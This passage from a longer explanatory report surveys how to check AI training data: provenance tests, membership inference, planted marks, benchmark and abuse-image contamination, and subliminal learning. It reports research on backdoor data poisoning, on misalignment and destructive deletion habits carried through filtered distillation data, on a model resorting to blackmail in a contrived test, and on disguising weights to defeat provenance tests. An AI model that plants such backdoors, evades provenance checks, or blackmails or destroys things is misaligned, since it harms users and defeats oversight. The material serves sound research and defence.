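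Many models have more than one ancestor, for instance when someone fine-tunes a fine-tuned model. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and test whether the one most similar to the suspect model is closer than chance would explain. If so, they add it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate passes. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only in the limit of very many prompts and covers only ancestors that are in the pool.

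| Method | What the investigator needs | Changes it mostly survived | Deliberate evasion tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's kit | Both models' weights | Fine-tuning, quantization, merged adapters | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, sturdier version | Both models' weights | Fine-tuning, removal of layers, new architecture | Yes, by retraining parts of single layers |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Ancestor's training order, suspect's answers | Fine-tuning, averaging several fine-tuned models | No |
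| Stemma | Ancestor's answer probabilities, suspect's text | Fine-tuning, merging, quantization, new system prompts | No |
| TokenPrint | Each model's likeliest next tokens | Fine-tuning, mild quantization | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from the suspect and every candidate | Up to two successive derivations | No |

An investigator can learn more from a model's weights and answers together than from either alone. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. For the models NVIDIA had built on its own weights, Qwen models made up 11.9 per cent of the nearest neighbours when compared by weights, almost exactly their share of the catalogue. They made up 20.4 per cent when compared by behaviour, against a share of 14.9 per cent. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training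 data, which might explain the difference, but the study could not rule out other causes.

### Was this record in the training data?

The owner of a book or an exam has the narrower question of whether the developer trained on that text. In the simplest form of membership inference, the owner concludes that it did if the model predicts the text unusually well. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many training records the tests find while wrongly flagging at most about 0.1 per cent of other records. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

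*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record. A developer accused in court could demonstrate this to the judge to discredit the evidence.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the owner of a text cannot determine a test's false positive rate without knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on that text. Researchers can make this comparison in a laboratory by training many small models with and without the text. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training.

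Researchers have tried to get round this by running the test on texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after it finished training. But newer articles mention new people and events, so a test that appears to detect training data may only be detecting dates. Choosing newer texts that closely resemble the old ones reduces this problem, but the test then detects little training data and applies to few cases.

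Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records. The dataset's owner compares the model's performance on the published data with its performance on similar material kept private, such as unpublished drafts of the same articles. If the model does consistently better on the published versions, the owner concludes that the developer trained on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that other sites quote published articles but not their drafts, so a model could do better on the published wording without having trained on the articles themselves.

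### Planting marks beforehand

The owner can solve the problem by adding something random before publication. Suppose a newspaper puts a random nine-digit number in an article, then later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the developer never used the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. In general, if the owner picks one mark at random from N possibilities and accuses the developer only when that mark ranks among the top k, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N. For a place in the top thousand out of a billion, that is one in a million. The owner can calculate this without knowing what else is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept long word-for-word extracts as evidence, since a model is very unlikely to produce them by chance.

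*Data Taggants* (2024) describes a way to mark image datasets without publishing the marks. The owner creates secret "keys", images of random patterns, and gives each a random label such as "teapot". The owner then slightly alters some of the real pictures so that a model trained on them will tend to give the keys their secret labels. The keys never appear in the dataset. In one experiment on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels, altering 0.1 per cent of the data led the trained model to rank the secret label among its top ten guesses for 87.5 per cent of the keys. An unrelated model would do so for about 1 per cent. With 20 keys, the chance that it would do so for five or more is less than two in a million.

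*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) extends the method to sound recordings. As the title suggests, the marks are a mild form of poisoned data, so a standard that bans all altered examples would ban them too. Owners must also add the marks before the developer collects the data, so the method can't help those whose books and articles have already been used to train today's models.

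### Why finding no link proves little

All these methods limit false accusations. A certificate of independence depends on the opposite error, which is failing to notice a real link.

Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of a base model's descendants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models. A buyer who refuses such descendants thinks a particular model has a 10 per cent chance of being one. Among 1,000 models with that same chance, 100 would be descendants, and the test would flag 80 of them and pass 20. It would also flag 9 of the 900 unrelated models and pass 891. A flag therefore raises the chance that the model is a descendant to about 90 per cent, while a pass lowers it to 2.2 per cent. A flag multiplies the odds of descent by 80, but a pass divides them by only about 5.

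A stricter p-value threshold makes this imbalance worse, because it makes a flag more convincing but adds almost nothing to a pass. With enough data, an investigator might cut the false accusation rate to one in 100 million while keeping the power at 80 per cent. A flag would then multiply the odds of descent by 80 million. A pass would still only divide them by 5, because the test would miss one descendant in five.

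The 80 per cent figure may also be too high. Researchers usually measure power on ordinary fine-tuned models, but a supplier with something to hide has reason to disguise its model. If the supplier shuffles the model's units, Zhu and colleagues' basic test flags a descendant about as often as an unrelated model, so the buyer learns nothing from a pass. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the same disguise works each time.

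A pass also covers only the ancestors that the investigator thought to check. Cisco's kit comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models, so "no match" means no match among those. Checking more models increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of 150 independent comparisons had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a model descended from none of them would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one. Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the test's power to detect real ancestors.

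Qiu and colleagues propose using a high p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" to support a developer's claim that its model is not derived from others. In their trials, models labelled unlinked averaged above 0.85, and true descendants scored close to zero. But the unlinked models also had known parents, which the benchmark had left out of the pool. They were derivatives too, and they scored high because they weren't compared with their parents.

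Tests for individual records can also miss a real link. A model may have trained on an article early and largely forgotten it, or the developer may have removed the newspaper's random number before training. A developer that wants to show independence therefore needs evidence from its own training run, such as random starting weights and a dataset that it committed to in advance. An outsider who finds no link can report which ancestors and records they checked, and how often the test would have detected a real link.

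## Can inspecting a dataset show that it contains no contaminants?

A buyer who has the dataset can search it directly instead of inferring its contents from a model. Some contaminants, such as an illegal image, a test question or a document with a planted trigger, are visible in a single record. An inspector can compare every record with a list of known contaminants, read a random sample, or have a program classify every record. These methods often find contaminants, but showing that none remain is much harder, because nobody can read billions of records and no list or program covers every possible contaminant.

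### Matching against known lists

LAION-5B is a collection of about 5.85 billion captions, each with a link to an image on the public web. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION had screened the links with filters it called rigorous (LAION, 2023), but Thiel found in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that they had let through links to child sexual abuse material.

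Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied largely on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that calculates a perceptual hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image is resized, so it can match altered copies to a database of known images. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find candidates that were not in any database. The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers thought the confirmed number was probably "a significant undercount". They examined about 32 million entries, concentrating on those that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe,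 so most of the dataset received little attention.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) says that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied 14 million hashes of known material and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied 2.2 million. Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had already hashed the images in its dataset in early 2023 to guard against poisoning, so it could compare the supplied hashes with its own without opening any links. It removed the 2,236 links that matched.

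The two charities' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of those matches. At least 1,089, nearly half, were found only because of Thiel's much shorter list. One likely reason is that Thiel's search could find resized or recompressed copies, which the ordinary hashes LAION compared would miss.

LAION says only that Re-LAION-5B is free of links to suspected abuse material known to the two charities as of July 2024. The check could not detect images that neither charity had catalogued. It also applies only to the images as they were in early 2023. If a website has since put a different image at the same address, a user will notice only by comparing the downloaded file's hash with LAION's. LAION also doesn't know how many of the 2,236 links led to illegal images, because it never opened them and many were probably dead. It argues that the total refutes estimates of many thousands, but this is true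 only of catalogued material.

Still, the claim is unusually precise. It specifies the contaminant, the lists and the date, so users can tell what it covers and repeat the check when the lists grow. LAION offers the dataset for research and strongly advises against building products with it.

Many dataset publishers have not done even this much. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019. A review found nearly 680 images of minors that were known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The review did not look for abuse material new to the Centre.

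### Searching for test questions

An inspector who is looking for test questions usually has the complete list, because the benchmark's publisher wrote it. The usual search looks for shared strings of text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

η = (number of strings that appear in the dataset) / (number of strings in the question)

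A question counts as clean if η, the share of its strings that appear in the dataset, is below 20 per cent, suspicious if η is from 20 to just under 80 per cent, and dirty if η is 80 per cent or more. A question with 100 strings therefore counts as clean even if 19 of them appear in the dataset.

Other teams use different thresholds. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of computer-written textbooks, rejected any document that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, developers looked for runs of eight words. They scanned their data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. Anyone who reused the data and wanted to test a model on one of the other 190 benchmarks would have to clean the data again.

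All these rules miss reworded questions. Suppose a test asks, "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9 of them at the market. How many sheep does the farmer have left?" A training document asks, "After selling nine of her seventeen sheep, how many does a farmer still own?" A model that learns the second question has learned the first, but the two share no run of more than two words, so a search for eight-word runs finds nothing. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search misses paraphrased and translated questions. By contrast, *FLUX* (2026), which presents a method of preparing web text for training, calls its training inputs "contamination-free" after a search of 62 million documents for exact and near-exact matches found 243. That search supports only the narrower claim that the developers removed the near-exact copies it detected, for nine benchmarks.

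An inspector can look for reworded questions by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Different questions on similar topics can also score highly, so the inspector usually asks a language model to judge whether the closest pairs are rewordings.

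Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3 in this way. They covered all the data used after pretraining and a 1 per cent sample of the rest, about 260 gigabytes of text. They found at least one duplicate in meaning for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of a set of harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. They then tried published cleaning methods on the duplicate pairs, and no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of them. Olmo's own filter removed 5.8 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1 per cent of the MBPP pairs.

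Compared with the researchers' own labels, the judge missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was a special case of the other. It also accepted up to 5.5 per cent of pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, that error rate could produce about 27 false matches per question, so the researchers had a stronger model recheck the pairs the judge had flagged. After the recheck, about a quarter of the CodeForces problems had no match, which suggests that few false matches remained.

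Not all of these duplicates are clearly contaminants. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a routine task that any large collection of code will contain. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, even when the example is more general. Banning all such examples would remove a good deal of ordinary teaching material.

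However, the duplicates can distort scores. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half, which had no reworded versions in the data, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell during training. Scores can therefore rise even on questions for which an inspector would find no duplicate.

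The search also revealed that one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since corrected this.

NVIDIA now combines a similarity search with a language-model judge. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it checked the post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the total. These matched 6 per cent of the benchmark questions. In two trials with contaminated samples that NVIDIA had made itself, the judge identified 87.5 and 79.1 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only one harmless sample. The judge only assesses pairs that the similarity search has shortlisted, so it cannot catch contamination that the search misses. If the search shortlists 90 per cent of the contaminated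 samples and the judge identifies 80 per cent of those, together they find 72 per cent.

Even a perfect search for reworded questions would miss other text that can raise scores, such as the article a test question was written from or a later discussion of the benchmark (*Excess Separability*, 2026). An inspector needs to decide in advance whether such text counts as a contaminant.

### Reading a random sample

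Only the person who planted the poisoned documents in a dataset has a list of them. Without that list, an inspector could read a random sample, but the sample may contain no poisoned documents even when the dataset has enough of them to do harm.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean data. They trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

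The team measured success by how much more unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. One hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model, but 250 did in models of every size up to 13 billion weights.

Gibberish is easy to measure but does relatively little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of poisoned examples would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, the team used the trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that normally follows.

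The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. Let p be the share of documents that are poisoned and n the number that a reviewer reads at random. The chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n must be about 3/p, which here is 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about 29 years of full-time work. The reviewer must also recognise the poisoned documents. Random tokens are easy to spot, but a subtler example might look like any other web page. A reviewer who recognises only half of the poisoned documents has to read twice as many documents for the same chance of finding one.

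The same formula shows how little a clean sample proves. Suppose a reviewer who can recognise any poisoned document reads 10,000 documents and finds none that are poisoned. The reviewer can then say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 0.03 per cent of the dataset is poisoned. A dataset of 260 million documents could still contain as many as 78,000 poisoned ones, over 300 times the number that was enough in the experiment.

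Sampling works much better for common contaminants. If 1 per cent of the documents lack a valid licence and a reviewer can recognise them, a random sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A sample could reasonably support a certificate that sets a limit of 1 per cent, but not one that rules out 250 contaminated documents.

### What an automated filter leaves behind

A classifier can read every document, which can make it much easier to detect that a dataset has been poisoned. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. From the 260 million documents, it would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned ones and about 260,000 others. A reviewer who read the flagged documents at random would need to read only about 3,500, instead of 3.1 million, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one.

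It is less helpful to someone who wants to certify that the problem has gone. If a dataset contains K contaminants and the filter has recall R, the number left is

K × (1 − R)

Whether a backdoor works depends on how many of the attacker's documents remain after filtering, so the recall a filter needs depends on how many the attacker planted. Suppose a standard allowed 100 to remain, because that many failed to plant a reliable backdoor in the experiment, though they might be enough for some other attack.

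| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave no more than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The inspector doesn't know K but can estimate it from what the filter caught. If the filter removed C genuine contaminants, about C × (1 − R)/R remain. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples. If they were all genuine contaminants and the similarity search missed nothing, about 3,000 contaminated samples would remain at a recall of 87.5 per cent, and about 5,500 at 79.1 per cent. For a given recall, a larger number of genuine removals implies that more contaminants remain, so a high count doesn't show that the cleaning was thorough.

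Adding a second filter helps if the two make different mistakes. Two independent filters that each miss 10 per cent of contaminants would together miss 1 per cent. But classifiers often learn from similar examples and so tend to miss the same things, which makes the combined miss rate higher. For *MONET* (2026), an image dataset that draws partly on LAION's, the developers first kept only LAION images that were also in the stricter version of Re-LAION. They then ran three classifiers and removed any image that at least one flagged, about 1.19 million in all. They say that no filtering pipeline can guarantee perfect coverage.

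The filter's recall is uncertain because an inspector can measure it only on contaminants that somebody has already found or made. Suppose a dataset contains 900 familiar contaminants and 100 unfamiliar ones, and a filter catches 99 per cent of the familiar ones but only 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The filter leaves 9 familiar contaminants and 80 unfamiliar ones, or 89 in total. An inspector who had tested it only on familiar examples would expect 10 to remain.

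Besides matching hashes, LAION removed entries that had suspicious keywords and an "unsafe" score above 0.95 from its classifier. It chose that threshold because the overwhelming majority of the known matches scored above 0.99. However, LAION also logged 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95. There may well be more, since Thiel had concentrated on entries that the classifier had already tagged as unsafe. If people look for illegal images mainly where a classifier gives high scores, they will rarely find the ones it misses, and its recall will seem better than it is. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to keep such material out of datasets collected from the web.

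No one knows how much removal is enough, either. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse images, treats it as an open question whether removing 99.9 per cent of such material from the training data would stop a model from learning to generate it. Researchers can't simply test this, because generating the images is illegal.

Measured recall is even less reliable when there is an attacker, who can choose examples unlike those the inspector used to test the filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A filter that judges one record at a time also cannot detect a trait that is not visible in any single record, such as the preference for owls passed on through number sequences.

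## Can filtered data still carry a trait of the model that wrote it?

A developer who trains a new model on another model's answers will usually delete the bad answers first, such as every answer that contains an insult. The new model can still pick up the older model's traits from the answers that remain, as the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues showed. Other new models in the same study picked up a tendency to give harmful answers. The team called the effect subliminal learning.

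### The experiments with numbers

The owl experiment had four steps.

1. The team took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and told it in its system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before any user's request, that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter discarded every answer that broke a strict format of numbers and separators.
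4. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, and asked this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The team repeated this with other animals and with trees. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they compared the students' 60 per cent with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That student had also trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference.

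*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) also describes a misaligned teacher, a model that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, but a student trained on the rest still became misaligned. A student also became misaligned after training on the teacher's written reasoning for maths problems, even though a filter had kept only correct and harmless solutions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which 29.55 per cent of the student's valid answers were classified as misaligned after it trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers.

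The filtered numbers seem to contain patterns that affect only models closely related to the teacher. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If the filter had missed references to owls, any student should have been able to pick them up.

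### Why copying numbers can change other behaviour

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and training on the trait shifts the teacher's weights slightly, by Δₜ. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent towards copying the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, which shifts its weights by Δₛ. The theorem states that

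Δₛ · Δₜ ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two shifts weight by weight and adding the results. A positive total means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, and zero means it has moved at right angles to that direction. The total is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises its squared error, a case that Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, works through. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight rises slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔₜ. With a step size of η, gradient descent moves the student by about ηJᵀJΔₜ, so

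Δₛ · Δₜ ≈ η|JΔₜ|²

A square can't be negative, and this one is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's shift did not change its outputs on those inputs.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how filtered data can pass on a trait. Its number score is a + b, its owl score is b, and both weights start at 0. Training on owls moves the teacher to a = 1 and b = 2, which gives it a number score of 3 and an owl score of 2. A student that also starts at 0 is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent raises its two weights equally until both reach 1.5 and the number scores match. The student's owl score is then 1.5, without any training on owls.

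A student with a different base model might instead have a number score of a − b. Gradient descent raises that score to 3 by moving the student to a = 1.5 and b = −1.5. This student copies the numbers equally well, but its owl score falls because its weights affect its outputs differently.

The theorem covers only a single small step, and it gives the direction of movement but not the distance. It also concerns the weights as a whole, so a student can move closer to its teacher overall without acquiring a particular trait. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones that stood for nothing. Kitkana and Arora trained the teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same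 starting weights to copy only the three spare outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on a digit, it recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, where guessing would give about 10 per cent.

At most steps, the student's update pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

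Small effects seem to accumulate in language models too. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each training example reflected the teacher's bias. That measure barely predicted the effect of a single training step on the example (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average bias and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of the increase comes from averaging over groups, which removes noise. The signal is therefore weakest when examples are judged one at a time.

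Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a more specific explanation for language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like adding one such vector, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote learns nearly the same vector. When they left the instruction in place but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

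On this account, the vector both makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. That change is specific to the model. Other models represent cats differently, so learning the same numbers doesn't push them towards cats. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo 3 with its own vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen2.5 with the same trait. The account also predicts that a preference should not transfer if steering can't produce it. Steering could not make Qwen favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and its students didn't acquire those preferences.

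### Is it only an effect of adapters?

Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect is much more fragile than it first seemed. A LoRA adapter's rank limits how many independent changes the adapter can make to each table of weights. In Qwen2.5, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights.

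The system prompt also mattered. The tested model's default prompt identifies it as Qwen. The researchers trained students to prefer wolves under one prompt and tested them under another. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf for students with rank-32 adapters. The original model mentioned one in 8.9 per cent of its answers.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
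|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when the Qwen prompt was used in both training and testing. When the same student was tested with an empty prompt, the rate fell to 12.9 per cent, about the same as for a student trained with the ChatGPT prompt. A small effect remained when the prompt was empty in both training and testing. The training and test inputs still shared the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the adapter appeared to respond to those.

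Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This instability also makes models harder to test. A tester who left the system prompt empty would see wolf answers rise from 8.9 to 12.9 per cent and might well pass the model, but customers who used the default prompt would get wolf answers half the time.

Blank and colleagues' results support the claim about adapters. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a language model, the student learned the teacher's vector more weakly and less consistently, and the hidden preference did not appear. They also found that transfer in language models depended on an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, strengthened the transfer 1.9-fold in Google's Gemma and 1.3-fold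 in Meta's Llama by adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student.

These findings are consistent with the theorem, which allows the student to move towards the teacher by too little to notice, or not at all. Adapters can't be the only cause of the effect, since the digit-recognising network had none. Nief and colleagues have shown that a visible change in an open language model's favourite animal seems to need an adapter of suitable rank.

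They could not test the student models that gave Cloud and colleagues their strongest results. Those models were trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. Many commercial fine-tuning services use adapters, and a company that sells a dataset rarely controls how its customers will train on it. To rely on the adapter explanation, a seller would have to restrict the certificate to customers who fine-tune all the weights. Even then, the evidence comes from a few small models and simple preferences.

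### More serious traits and larger datasets

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a student model could pick up an unsafe habit, deleting things, from filtered data. They fine-tuned a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest. They gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive or flag for review. Its first substantive action was destructive 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

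Some of that increase came from the style of the training data. The teacher wrote short plans that committed to one action at once, and a control teacher, trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, wrote in the same style. The control's student chose a destructive action 6.9 per cent of the time. In a more realistic version of the test, where the agent could investigate before acting and its commands took effect, 33.9 per cent of the student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control's student and 6.4 per cent for the original model. Results varied greatly between training runs. In the first test, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave rates of 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent, so a single clean run would be weak evidence about the dataset.

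The filter may have increased the transfer. It removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control's. If it removed plans for some kinds of task more often than others, the remaining selection could itself carry information about the teacher, which nobody would notice by reading the plans one by one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter removed few of the larger models' plans and those models still passed on the habit. Dang and colleagues also had another language model review the filtered plans. It removed one of 1,200, and the transfer did not fall.

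The amount of data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on filtered examples from a teacher that had been instructed to be evil. After 10,000 examples, 10.7 per cent of the student's answers were unsafe. After 40,000, 33.7 per cent were unsafe, compared with 2 per cent for a control. A buyer who trained a trial model on only a quarter of the data would have underestimated the rate of unsafe answers by a factor of about three.

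A small trial can also point to the wrong trait. With few examples, a student whose teacher preferred tigers might prefer lions. At 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out from all the alternatives for only 2 of 16 animals, and at 40,000 it did so for 14. Repeating the same examples did not have this effect. When Dong and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed, the trait grew stronger with the number of different examples. Their study and the one by Dang and colleagues both trained adapters, so neither resolves the objection that Nief and colleagues raised. But both show that, with adapters, the effect extends beyond trivial preferences.

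Some properties transfer much more easily than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared how well knowledge of a test and a backdoor transfer. To measure the transfer of test knowledge, they fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and trained students only on number sequences that those teachers wrote. The students' GPQA scores rose by about 3 points on average. This is thin evidence that test answers can get past every search for test questions. The paper reports a control for only one student. That student's score rose by 2 points with numbers from a teacher that had never seen GPQA and by 3.5 with numbers from the GPQA teacher, a difference of three questions on a test of this size.

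The result was clearer for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The same student scored 56.3 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher trained on ARC's practice questions, and 47.4 per cent after training on the control's numbers. The first teacher had not seen the test questions, so the gain reflects skill at that kind of question, not leaked answers.

For the backdoor, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers refused at least 99 per cent of these requests. Students trained on text from these teachers refused about 1 per cent of triggered requests, roughly the same as before training. But a student can also train on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the one token the teacher picked. Students trained this way on ordinary prompts refused up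 to 85.5 per cent of triggered requests, without having seen any example of the backdoor in use.

One likely reason is that a fondness for owls slightly affects everything the teacher writes, while a backdoor affects its text only when the trigger appears. Dang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase. None of its students inherited the habit, although this teacher had learned its habit less thoroughly than the other teachers had learned theirs.

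### Deleting answers and replacing them

Traits can also survive filtering without subliminal learning. Number sequences are unusually narrow data, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning data are similarly broad. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal study of such data, prompted by the observation that filtering often worked surprisingly poorly.

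The team studied two odd behaviours in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026, which the team called date confusion, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test that gave it the opportunity. To find the source, the team fine-tuned the model's base version in two runs, using the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data but different answers. Both behaviours persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, but largely went away with the answers Olmo's makers had used, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have made the difference.

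They then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on date confusion, but keeping them and swapping in Olmo's answers removed it. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for just one of these small groups, and Olmo's for all other prompts, was enough to produce the corresponding behaviour.

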